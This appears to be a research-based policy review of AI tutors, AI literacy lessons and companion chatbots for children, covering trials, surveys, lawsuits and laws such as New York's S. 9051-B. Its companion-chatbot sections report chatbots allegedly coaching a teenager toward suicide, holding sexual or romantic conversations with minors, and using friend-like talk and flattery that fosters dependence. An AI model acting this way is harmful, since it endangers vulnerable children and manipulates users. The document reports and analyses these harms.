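An instruction to withhold answers doesn't specify how a chatbot should help. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, studied 1,260 sessions between university students and an AI chemistry tutor that helped them plan solutions without giving the solutions away. They also had tutors with different instructions respond to 150 moments when a student was stuck. A tutor with no restrictions gave the answer about half the time, while one told only to withhold answers asked another question every time.

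Questions worked best at first and less well the longer a student stayed stuck. When a scripted question failed, 28% of students recovered if the tutor repeated it, compared with 40% if the tutor addressed their mistake directly. Students who gave up early had often kept answering questions about concepts without ever reaching the calculation. These are associations, and some students may have been harder to help whatever the tutor did. But the results suggest a tutor should start with a question, then point out the error, and finally work through one of the steps.

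Younger pupils get frustrated as well. In the British trial, 44% of the tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages changed the pace, often because it kept asking questions after a pupil had understood. One tutor described children who wanted to know if they could leave. Without those edits, many pupils might have stopped paying attention.

*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of Chinese junior high pupils, found that those short of time because of heavy homework resisted sequences of questions they couldn't skip. Some looked at the answer first to decide how much effort a problem needed, which the researchers consider a sensible strategy. Pupils also rejected correct solutions that used methods from outside their syllabus, and they often couldn't follow text explanations of geometry because they couldn't picture the extra lines. If a tutor ignores these problems, its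 users will probably switch to an ordinary chatbot that gives them the answer straight away.

*Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports on a Stanford review which found that AI worked best when it supported human tutors and that the evidence for AI-only tutoring was much less convincing. In two randomised trials, 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. New York's pilots should at least avoid such low use because a teacher supervises them.

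## Lessons in safe and effective AI use: what teaching changes

An AI tutor with guardrails guides pupils only while they are using it, and most children do their schoolwork with open chatbots. A lesson could teach them to ask ChatGPT for a hint instead of an answer. Few studies have tested whether children then do so, and most of those were small and lasted a few days. The two strongest trials of advice on using AI involved university students, and their results conflict.

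### What AI lessons contain and what researchers measure

Most AI literacy courses explain how chatbots produce text, why they make mistakes, and how to protect personal data. New York's two lessons a year cover these topics. Some courses add practice in writing prompts, the instructions a user types into a chatbot. UNESCO's competency framework for students (2024) is more ambitious and has pupils work towards designing their own AI systems. Beijing has required at least eight lessons a year since autumn 2025.

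Most evaluations have relied on pupils' own views of what they learned. In *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), pupils aged 12 to 17 at three state high schools in New South Wales rated their own knowledge and confidence before and after a single workshop. Such ratings can rise simply because pupils have just heard the right answers. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) came closer to measuring behaviour by having an AI grade the prompts of 111 secondary pupils in East Asia who were taught to use a chatbot for study. But pupils who write good prompts in class may still paste their homework into a chatbot at home. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a study of Greek high school pupils, cites earlier work which found that most school trials of this sort were small, short and largely confined to science and technology.

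*Exploring the Applications of Generative AI in High School STEM Education* (2025) compared classes with no AI, classes with AI, and classes with both AI and AI literacy lessons. Pupils who had the lessons improved, while those who used AI without them did worse than those who had no AI. However, the paper acknowledges that the school timetable may have put stronger pupils in one of the classes, so the lessons may not have caused the improvement.

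#### A workshop that changed behaviour

The best evidence that lessons change how children use AI comes from one French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how chatbots work and fail. Pupils then practised in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it if the answer was poor.

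Two days later, all the pupils spent 90 minutes working on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers did not tell pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
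| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were more sceptical of the poor prompts but not clearly more so of the good ones, which suggests that they had learned to judge prompts and not just to distrust them. Pupils who had not attended often did worse by rewriting a good prompt, scoring about 4 points lower than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils did not score lower when they rewrote one.

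The gain in scores is about 0.3 SD, but pupils were scored on work they did with a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what they learned. The gain is also less certain than it looks. The timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in science ability, and Clerc and colleagues analysed the pupils as individuals even though whole classes had the workshop or missed it. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less keen, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

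The study also casts doubt on the questionnaires that other evaluations rely on. Pupils' reported attitudes to AI and familiarity with it had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01) and did not predict how they handled the prompts. A course could therefore raise pupils' confidence without changing what they do.

A smaller experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), which Clerc and colleagues cite, had a worse result. High school pupils read a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then solved maths puzzles using ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong suggestions about half the time. Reading the text did not clearly reduce this, and it led them to ignore more of the correct suggestions. The results may differ because the French pupils had practised judging answers, while these pupils had only read about it.

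### Written advice for university students

Schools would have little need for lessons in AI use if written advice were enough to teach children good habits. Two randomised trials tested such advice on students old enough to follow it and measured their unaided performance.

#### Three emails in Chile

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built an econometrics assistant on ChatGPT from ten semesters of notes, problem sets, exams and solutions, and made it available to every student on the course. As the final exam approached, he sent half of the students three emails telling them to treat the assistant as a tutor, work through problems step by step, generate practice questions and check its answers.

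The trial covered 289 students at a selective university. Their average age was nearly 22, and about three-quarters had been to private high schools. Those sent the emails scored 0.22 SD higher in the final exam, which would move a median student to about the 59th percentile. The pass rate rose from 65% to about 77%. Among business students, whose exam had multiple-choice and written-answer questions, the gain came entirely from the written answers.

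The effect on students who read the advice may be larger, because 35% of those who weren't meant to get it said they had seen it, about half of them through friends. Allowing for this, Gallegos estimates a gain of 0.39 SD for students who saw the advice only because of the emails. But the interval for the main result runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 SD, so the benefit could be very small.

Gallegos goes too far in concluding that guidance matters more than adoption. The conclusion rests on an earlier set of emails that only encouraged students to use the assistant and had no detectable effect on the midterm (0.05 SD). But the interval for that result runs from about −0.17 to 0.28 SD, which includes the gain from the guidance emails, and the midterm mattered less to students than the final, which decided whether they could go on to a master's degree. The guidance emails also raised the share of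 students using the assistant by 11 percentage points, as much as the encouragement had, so they may have worked partly by getting more students to use a good revision tool. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* is more cautious and warns that the result may not carry over to other subjects or students.

#### Advice at Nottingham

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, tested brief written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT in an experiment with 572 students at the University of Nottingham. The students had 15 minutes to study Esperanto, an invented language that few people know, and about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could browse the web but not use AI, a second could use ChatGPT, and a third could use ChatGPT and got the advice. All then took an exam without help and could earn money for correct answers.

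Students with the advice did no better in the exam than those without it. Contractor and Reyes calculate that students with ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD above the browsing group, and students with ChatGPT and advice scored 0.12 SD below it. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. With about 190 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from the advice, but a benefit as large as the one in Chile is unlikely.

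Franco and colleagues found that students who pasted more practice questions into ChatGPT did worse in the exam. But discouraging pasting might not help, because weaker or less motivated students may paste more, and typing their own questions wouldn't make them stronger or more motivated.

The advice seemed to help women with high grades most, while its effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. The trial's registration, *The Effects of Generative AI on Learning* (2024), had listed gender and grades as subgroups to examine, which makes the pattern a little more credible than one noticed afterward. This matters for teachers because advice that mainly helps strong students would widen the gap between them and weaker ones.

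#### Why the two trials differ

The Chilean students had a strong reason to act on the advice and days in which to do it, so they could generate practice questions, try them, and come back the next evening. The Nottingham students had only about 20 minutes. Asking ChatGPT to explain a rule left them less time to practise it, and students with AI did attempt fewer practice questions. The assistant in Chile also contained many old exam questions, so practising with it was unusually good preparation.

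Better habits don't always lead to better marks. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) examined short instruction in using AI for learning with about 430 students on an introductory programming course. Their prompting improved, and they reported using what they had learned more than once a week without being asked. Yet average final exam marks were between 67% and 71% in all four versions of the study, and the differences could easily be due to chance. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, a registered trial of AI training for university students, is designed to measure both the share of prompts that are more than a pasted question and marks in a closed-book exam, so it should show whether the two improve together.

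None of the participants in these trials was a child. A 21-year-old who has to pass econometrics wants to learn it for the exam, but a 13-year-old with a worksheet due tomorrow may only want to finish it. The gain of 0.22 SD is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what three emails would do for children that age.

### Older lessons about the internet

Schools have taught internet safety for more than two decades, so researchers have a longer record to study than they do for AI lessons. Much of that record is disappointing. *Interventions to Prevent and Reduce Cyber Abuse of Youth* (Mishna et al., 2011), a systematic review of only three studies, found that internet safety programmes increased children's knowledge of online risks but did not significantly change their risky behaviour. D.A.R.E., a school drug-prevention programme, also taught children a good deal about drugs but did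 little to change their behaviour.

In *Youth Internet Safety Education*, Finkelhor and colleagues (2021) compared what internet safety programmes teach with research on how young people come to harm online and what makes prevention lessons work. They argue that online dangers overlap heavily with offline ones, since the children who are bullied or sexually exploited online are often also at risk offline. They therefore recommend adding internet material to evidence-based programmes on bullying, relationships and sexual abuse instead of creating a separate internet safety course. A good anti-bullying programme that covers deepfakes, for example, may do more than an AI course with a single slide on them.

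Programmes against cyberbullying have done better. Polanin and colleagues (2022) combined 50 studies with about 45,000 participants and estimated that the programmes reduced cyberbullying by 0.18 SD and being cyberbullied by 0.13 SD. If 15% of pupils would otherwise have bullied someone online, a reduction of 0.18 SD would lower that to about 11%. An earlier meta-analysis by Gaffney and colleagues (2019) estimated reductions of 10–15% for cyberbullying and about 14% for being cyberbullied. Both rely on self-reports, and pupils who have spent weeks hearing that cyberbullying is wrong may be less willing to admit to it. Most follow-ups were also short.

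Lessons in checking sources are closest to what an AI course tries to teach. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) reports on six 50-minute lessons that taught American high school pupils a habit observed in professional fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar website almost at once to see what other sites say about it. Teachers in one urban district were trained to give the lessons in government classes. The study compared 499 pupils in classes with and without the lessons, matched rather than randomly assigned. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible.

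This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because pupils had to evaluate real websites. However, they knew they were taking a test, and they may not spend the minute or two it takes to check who runs a website when they are scrolling at home. The study also didn't follow pupils in later years. The habit may need updating too, since a pupil who leaves a website to search for its owner now often gets an AI-written summary at the top of the results.

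### Where teaching breaks down

#### Knowing without practising

Warning students that AI can harm their learning may not teach them anything new. At the end of the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning in college. Of those who mentioned any effect, 69% described both a way it helps and a way it hurts, and the most common idea was that the effect depends on how you use it. Yet more than a third of those who had used ChatGPT in the experiment had let it do at least some of the work for them.

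Students seem to learn more about AI from experience. Those who had worked without it thought it would have raised their test scores by 25.5 percentage points. Those who had access to it thought it had raised theirs by 3 points, close to the actual 3.9. Since the researchers assigned students at random, trying the tool and then sitting a test without it probably corrected their expectations. A teacher could copy this with little effort by having pupils practise one topic with a chatbot and another without, then giving a short test on both. Nobody has yet tried this as a lesson and measured what pupils do afterwards.

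Most New York high school pupils, who are outside the pilots, won't get such practice at school.

#### Lessons that rely on AI being wrong

Many AI lessons try to make pupils careful by showing them that chatbots make mistakes. This was good advice in 2023. In the Turkish maths trial, the open chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and many pupils copied its errors without understanding them, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Today's models seldom get high school maths wrong, so pupils who check the answers will usually find them right and may reasonably stop checking. Lessons that teach only distrust will persuade fewer pupils each year, and they leave out the fact that pupils learn nothing by copying a correct answer.

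#### Teachers without training

The trials that worked gave teachers a lot of support. Wineburg's teachers had training before they began, and the French workshop had a full script and slides. Ordinary schools often have neither. The Australian researchers point out that teachers' confidence with AI varies widely and that schools differ in their equipment. The same gap in support may partly explain why D.A.R.E. did worse than university-run drug programmes.

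#### Incentives

The most serious obstacle is that schools reward finished homework, which pupils can now hand in without learning anything. In the model by Contractor and Reyes, students who value learning less are more likely to let AI write for them, and anything that weakens the link between effort and marks, such as grade inflation, makes the problem worse. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish trial, told PsyPost that students tend to treat ordinary chatbots as "a way to get homework done rather than to learn".

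In the Chinese study of unsupervised homework, pupils who used AI got higher homework scores and lower exam scores, and the homework scores came first. A lesson can explain this to pupils, but it can't change how they are marked. The emails in Chile arrived just before an exam that students had to take without AI, so following the advice was in their own interest within days. Schools that want lessons to work could therefore give more weight to work done in class, so that using a chatbot as a tutor improves pupils' marks sooner. This would probably help even pupils who had no lessons, which is a reason to keep the marking rules the same in every class when testing lessons.

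### Lessons reach the home, where school blocks don't

Supporters of teaching have a strong reply to these criticisms. Blocking AI on school devices doesn't stop students from using it elsewhere, and nearly all older American teenagers who use AI have it on their own devices. Lessons can affect how they use it there, even if only slightly.

There is some evidence that teaching can change behaviour outside the lesson. School programmes have modestly reduced cyberbullying, much of which happens on pupils' own phones outside school hours. This suggests that they can influence behaviour that no teacher sees. In Chile, the advice spread to students who had not been sent it. In the programming course, a few students said without prompting that they had applied what they learned to other subjects, mostly maths. But no study has followed school pupils home after an AI lesson and recorded what they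 type, so although lessons could do something that blocks can't, it is not known whether they do. The argument for lessons also doesn't apply equally to all children. A 10-year-old who has never used a chatbot may learn from a lesson how to start, and none of the trials included children that young.

Reaching the home also requires the lesson to last. The table compares the time that some successful lessons took with New York's.

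| Lessons | Age | Teaching time | Result | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI workshop, France | 13–15 | 2 hours | More follow-up questions, +0.3 SD with AI available | 2 days later |
| Checking online sources, US | High school | 5 hours | Better judgement of websites | After the lessons |
| Alcohol lessons, UK | 12–14 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 17% drank heavily, against 26% | About a year later |
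| Abstinence lessons, US | 12 | 8 hours | 67% still abstinent, against 53% | Two years later |
| AI lessons, New York | 14–18 | 1½ hours a year | Not yet known | – |

New York gives pupils less time in a year than any of the successful programmes took in total. The two with results lasting a year or more each took over six hours. Time alone doesn't explain success, since the federal abstinence programmes were long but failed, and three emails raised exam scores in Chile. No one has given the same AI lessons for two hours to some classes and eight hours to others, so we don't know how many hours are enough.

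Ninety minutes may be enough to teach one habit, such as trying a problem before asking for a hint, if pupils spend most of the time practising it. It can hardly also cover how AI works, privacy, bias and the school's rules. The French workshop, which covered less, would take up sixteen months of New York's lesson time.

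## Companion chatbots: evidence of harm and limits on features for minors

Exams can measure what pupils fail to learn when a chatbot does their homework, but the possible harms of companion chatbots are much harder to measure. A lonely 13-year-old might grow so attached to one that she stops seeing her friends. It might draw her into sexual conversations, or respond badly when she writes that she wants to die. Instructing a chatbot to withhold homework answers doesn't address these risks, and neither does blocking it on school laptops if she talks to it at night on her own phone.

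Some cases are disturbing, but researchers don't know how often these chatbots harm teenagers. Governments and companies have acted anyway. Some want to bar under-18s from companion chatbots, while others would let them use chatbots that can't flirt, claim to have feelings or act like a friend.

### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend on what counts as a companion. Common Sense Media found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one and that 52% did so at least a few times a month, according to Yanes (2026), *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. But that survey counted ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them to talk about their day or share their feelings. Only 9% of teenagers told Pew they had used Character.AI, where people chat with characters created by other users,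 according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

Questions about emotional support give figures in between. RAND found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey implies that about 32% of 9- to 17-year-olds had talked to AI about feelings or personal problems. Most teenagers who confide in a chatbot are therefore probably using a general-purpose one, so a law limited to companion apps would miss them.

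### Evidence of harm

#### What teenagers report

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier attributed to 13- to 17-year-olds. Some posters said chatbots comforted them, or let them try out identities and rehearse difficult conversations. Others described emotional dependence, withdrawal from friends, trouble at school, or characters that turned romantic or sexual when the user didn't want it. Posters who knew the chatbot was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief.

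The posts show that these things happen, but not how often. The search favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or social problems, so the sample leans towards teenagers in difficulty. The classifier also estimated ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, and nobody could check those ages.

In the preregistered experiment *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested a likely cause of attachment, the way the chatbot talks. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and said that AI doesn't have feelings.

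Among children who expressed a view, 67% preferred the friendly chatbot, 14% preferred the neutral one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents were about twice as likely as children to choose the neutral one (29%). Children felt closer to the friendly chatbot and trusted it more, but did not find it significantly more helpful. Compared with children who preferred the neutral chatbot, those who preferred the friendly one had worse family relationships (by about 0.5 standard deviations) and more anxiety (by about 0.6).

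This suggests that the children most at risk of relying on a chatbot are also the most drawn to one that acts like a friend. It doesn't show that such chatbots make children anxious, because the children read only two conversations about a mild problem. The sample was also unusual, since 58% had used a companion app, far more than Pew's figure for Character.AI would suggest. The neutral chatbot was less warm as well as more open about being a machine. It said things like "Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork", which would appeal to few 12-year-olds. Kim and colleagues did not test a warm chatbot that was open about being a machine, which might have kept most of the appeal.

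#### Lawsuits and company documents

Several families say that a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI after the death of her teenage son, who she said had been in an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with one of its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026), McQue describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, claiming among other things that ChatGPT had harmed children.

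A child's use of a chatbot before her suicide is not evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. Pew found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and teenagers at risk used them as much as others do, about 64% of the teenagers who die by suicide would be users. The evidence in these cases is the conversations, which can show whether a chatbot discouraged a child from seeking help or endorsed what she was planning, but not whether she would have lived without it. The courts may not resolve that question either. The Florida case ended in a settlement, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026).

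Company documents are better evidence of what chatbots were allowed to do, because they set the rules for a whole product. Fortune (2025) reported that Reuters had obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta has since said it blocks its chatbots from having inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with them.

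#### Tests in which researchers pose as teenagers

Researchers can also test chatbots by writing to them as a child would. Some of the studies that Namvarpour and colleagues review tested how chatbots handle an adolescent in crisis. Others documented harmful advice and sexual conversations that continued after the user said they were a minor.

These tests are good at finding failures but poor at measuring how common they are. If a chatbot keeps flirting with a tester who has said she is 14, its safeguards have failed, whatever her real age. But if 30 of a tester's 100 difficult messages get bad replies, the 30% failure rate applies only to those messages, and children may rarely send messages like them. The results also go out of date when a company changes its model, so a test from 2024 is weak evidence about the chatbots children use now.

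#### Long-term studies and trials

In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, to use them more for companionship and to share more about themselves. Those who were more engaged at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

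The links were weak. Starting one standard deviation above average in intensity of use was associated, through continued heavy use, with well-being only about 0.03 SD lower a year later. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who falls out with her friends may turn to a chatbot because she is lonely. The study covered Character.AI users in general, and teenagers could be more or less affected.

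Randomised trials avoid uncertainty about the direction of causation, but so far they have mainly involved adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games were more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD. Participants were also told to chat every day, which is different from seeking out a companion after a bad day at school. The result is therefore only mildly reassuring about ordinary users and provides almost no evidence about vulnerable ones.

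#### Benefits

Children may lose a source of help if adults take these chatbots away. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports on a July 2026 survey in which many young people said they had turned to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual. Some of these young people may have had nobody else they felt able to tell. A chatbot could do a lot of good by helping a child tell a parent, or a lot of harm by offering to keep the secret.

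Other benefits are smaller but probably more common. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) studied how young people use Character.AI for comfort, for fun and to work out who they are. The same researchers wrote in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) that the company's age limit had also ended creative and playful experiments. Some short studies have found that talking to a companion makes adults feel less lonely. No trial has yet tested whether this holds for 14-year-olds, so the evidence of benefit to teenagers is as limited as the evidence of harm.

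### Barring the child or barring the feature

A government can bar children below a certain age from companion chatbots, as Australia does with social media accounts. It can also let children use them but require the chatbots to behave differently with them. The table shows how the main rules combine the two approaches.

| Rule | What it bars for under-18s | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York law | 12 kinds of feature, in nearly all chatbots | In force from 1 January 2027 |
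| UK plan | Romantic and sexual chatbots entirely, intimate features in others | Announced in June 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI (draft) | Companionship services without a guardian's permission | Draft in December 2025, rules introduced in July 2026 |
| GUARD Act, US Senate | AI companions entirely | Passed committee in April 2026 |
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat | Since 25 November 2025 |

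#### New York's list

New York already had a law covering users of all ages. Since 2025 it has required companion chatbots to direct users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate. The chatbots must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and in chats lasting over three hours. The Reddit posts suggest that such reminders may do little for teenagers who are already attached to a chatbot, because they know it isn't human.

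The new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, changes what chatbots may do. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions, even when it is playing a fictional character
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
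- offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about her emotions
- use personal information that she gave it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- encourage her to keep secrets, isolate herself or avoid seeking help
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- produce sexually explicit content.

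The list also bars deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is sentient and putting engagement ahead of safety. The attorney general can add features to the list and seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The limits apply to adults too until the company has checked their age.

Few people would defend a chatbot that urges a child to keep secrets, but other parts of New York's list of prohibited behaviors cover some ordinary conversation. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class seems to break the rule against posing as a human character, and one that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" may be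 claiming a professional relationship.

The rule on memory involves a more serious trade-off. It protects a child's privacy and makes it harder for a chatbot to build the shared history that makes it feel like a friend. But if a child tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about hurting herself, the chatbot may not use that on Wednesday when she asks an ambiguous question about medicines. Companies could reduce this risk by responding cautiously to every such question from a minor, though that would also frustrate a child doing biology homework.

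The technology industry group Tech:NYC has a different objection, that the law could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, according to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made a similar complaint about an earlier draft, adding that the draft would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools. Nothing on the list stops a chatbot from explaining quadratic equations. The law also exempts tools for research or technical help that can't respond on other topics, which might cover a tutor limited to maths.

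The objection is stronger as a prediction of what companies will do. If a company can't tell whether "great question!" counts as flattery and faces a $25,000 penalty for each wrong guess, it may find it cheaper to ban users under 18. The law would then keep children off chatbots altogether, although legislators chose to limit features.

California took another route in September 2026, requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to reduce those risks and submit to an independent audit. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. This approach gives companies more freedom to find safe designs, but its success depends on how demanding the auditors are. McQue reports that companies including Google have helped write state rules while seeking exemptions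 for some of their main products. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would leave most of the teenagers who confide in AI outside the rules.

#### Britain, China and the US Senate

The UK government's plan, announced on 15 June 2026, would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer romantic or sexual role-play and require other chatbots to restrict intimate features for them. The government expects to put legislation before Parliament by the end of the year, and the first restrictions could start in spring 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children*.

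Critics think the plan targets the wrong chatbots. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that it could miss general companion apps, where users can create characters and become emotionally dependent on them. Madeline Reinecke, an Oxford researcher who works with young people as co-researchers, says they consider AI romance an unlikely problem. They worry more about relying on AI for emotional support and trusting answers that only sound expert. For under-16s, Reinecke would restrict features in all chatbots that make them seem human or keep people talking. Her proposal resembles New York's approach, but with a lower age limit.

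China's draft relies more on parents and on monitoring. A guardian would have to give permission before a minor could use an "emotional companionship" service, and could limit its use and receive summaries of the chats. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to take a break after two hours, and switch suspected minors into a special mode. If any user clearly raised self-harm, a human would take over the conversation, and the company would also contact the guardian if the user was a minor. Zhao reports in *China's new AI rules* that China introduced its rules on human-like AI in July 2026. The final wording may differ from the draft. Singer and Sheehan expected regulators to soften at least the requirement that companies get users' consent before training models on their conversations.

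Involving parents could save a child's life. But a boy who is afraid of his father, or who hasn't told his parents that he is gay, may stop confiding in anyone if his father gets a summary of his chats. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum has warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the child thought was private could also make a crisis worse.

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill, is the most direct attempt to keep children off companion chatbots. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to verify users' ages (Medill, 2026). Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urged them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate does not seem to have voted on it yet. The House passed its own package of online safety bills in late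 June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called that package "toothless", which makes a quick agreement unlikely.

#### What companies have done

Character.AI added parental controls, stricter content filters and a two-hour daily cap before barring under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. It later offered them a more restricted format. The company had come under public and legal pressure over suicides, so the ban doesn't prove that the milder measures had failed.

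OpenAI still allows teenagers to use ChatGPT. In September 2025 it announced controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's. It also said it would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treat anyone it was unsure about as under 18. Parental controls work only if parents set them up and the teenager doesn't open a second account. Age prediction doesn't depend on parents, but it can misjudge a user's age.

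### What age checks cost

Limits on features and limits on users both require a way to tell who is a child. In Australia, platforms had never asked half the children who kept their social media accounts to confirm their age. New York has tried to avoid this by requiring companies to give a user the restricted version until they have checked that she is an adult. They may accept her word that she is under 18.

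Age-check mistakes do less harm when a rule limits features for children than when it bars them from a chatbot altogether. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them children, and its age check is right 90% of the time for both children and adults. It will treat 10,000 children as adults and 90,000 adults as children. If the rule bars children, those adults lose the chatbot until they can prove their age. If the rule limits features, they can still use it to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet, and lose only the features that make it act like a friend.

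A company can therefore be stricter under a feature limit. If it treated everyone who seems younger than 25 as a child, far fewer children would get through, and it would not lose many adult customers. This is the best argument for limiting features, and it holds even if companion chatbots turn out to be quite harmful.

Age checks also reduce privacy, more so here than on a video site, because people tell companion chatbots things they would not post. An identity document can connect a name to those conversations, while estimating age from behaviour means analysing how someone uses the service. New York requires companies to delete age data after the check and to offer at least one method that doesn't need a government document or that lets the user stay anonymous to the company. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report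 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that age verification was already ineffective for social media. The report favours parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But companies can't apply a safeguard only to children without knowing which users are children. Applying safeguards to everyone makes sense when they stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, but would be hard to justify when they limit flattery.

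### What barred users did next

When Character.AI cut off under-18s, some of them grieved. One teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025). Such posts show how strong the attachment could be, which supports the case for a limit. They also show that ending the relationship suddenly can be distressing.

Some teenagers probably never left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says the app's age limits are weakly enforced because users can sign up with a false age, and it reports anecdotes of young people still getting in. Others may have moved to rival services, which CMS says small developers set up and advertised on social media to the teenagers Character.AI had turned away. These services are cheap to build and generally much less safe. Neither source has figures, so it is not known how many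 teenagers gave up companion chatbots, switched to a worse one or began confiding in ChatGPT. If most switched to the small apps, Character.AI's decision may have left them worse off.

New York's law should leave users there with no reason to switch to a large competitor, because every big chatbot will have to follow the same rules. It will do less about small foreign apps, which the attorney general may struggle to identify or fine. It could also cause the same kind of grief in January, since a girl may feel she has a different companion when her chatbot stops calling itself her friend and can't mention what she told it last week.

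## Which findings carry over to children's use of AI

People on both sides of the debate over AI in schools cite phone bans. *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* (Haimson), a petition from New York parent and teacher groups, calls the phone ban there "an overwhelming success" that came ten years too late. Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, treats phone bans as a warning, because test scores hardly changed when American schools locked phones away. Both comparisons assume that chatbots are a lot like phones.

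### When borrowed evidence applies

In studies of restrictions, findings about how people respond to a rule carry over to AI more easily than findings about what happens to people who stop using a product. Responses include how many people obey the rule and what the others do instead. A 13-year-old who gave Snapchat a false birthday can give Character.AI the same one, but the two products may affect her quite differently.

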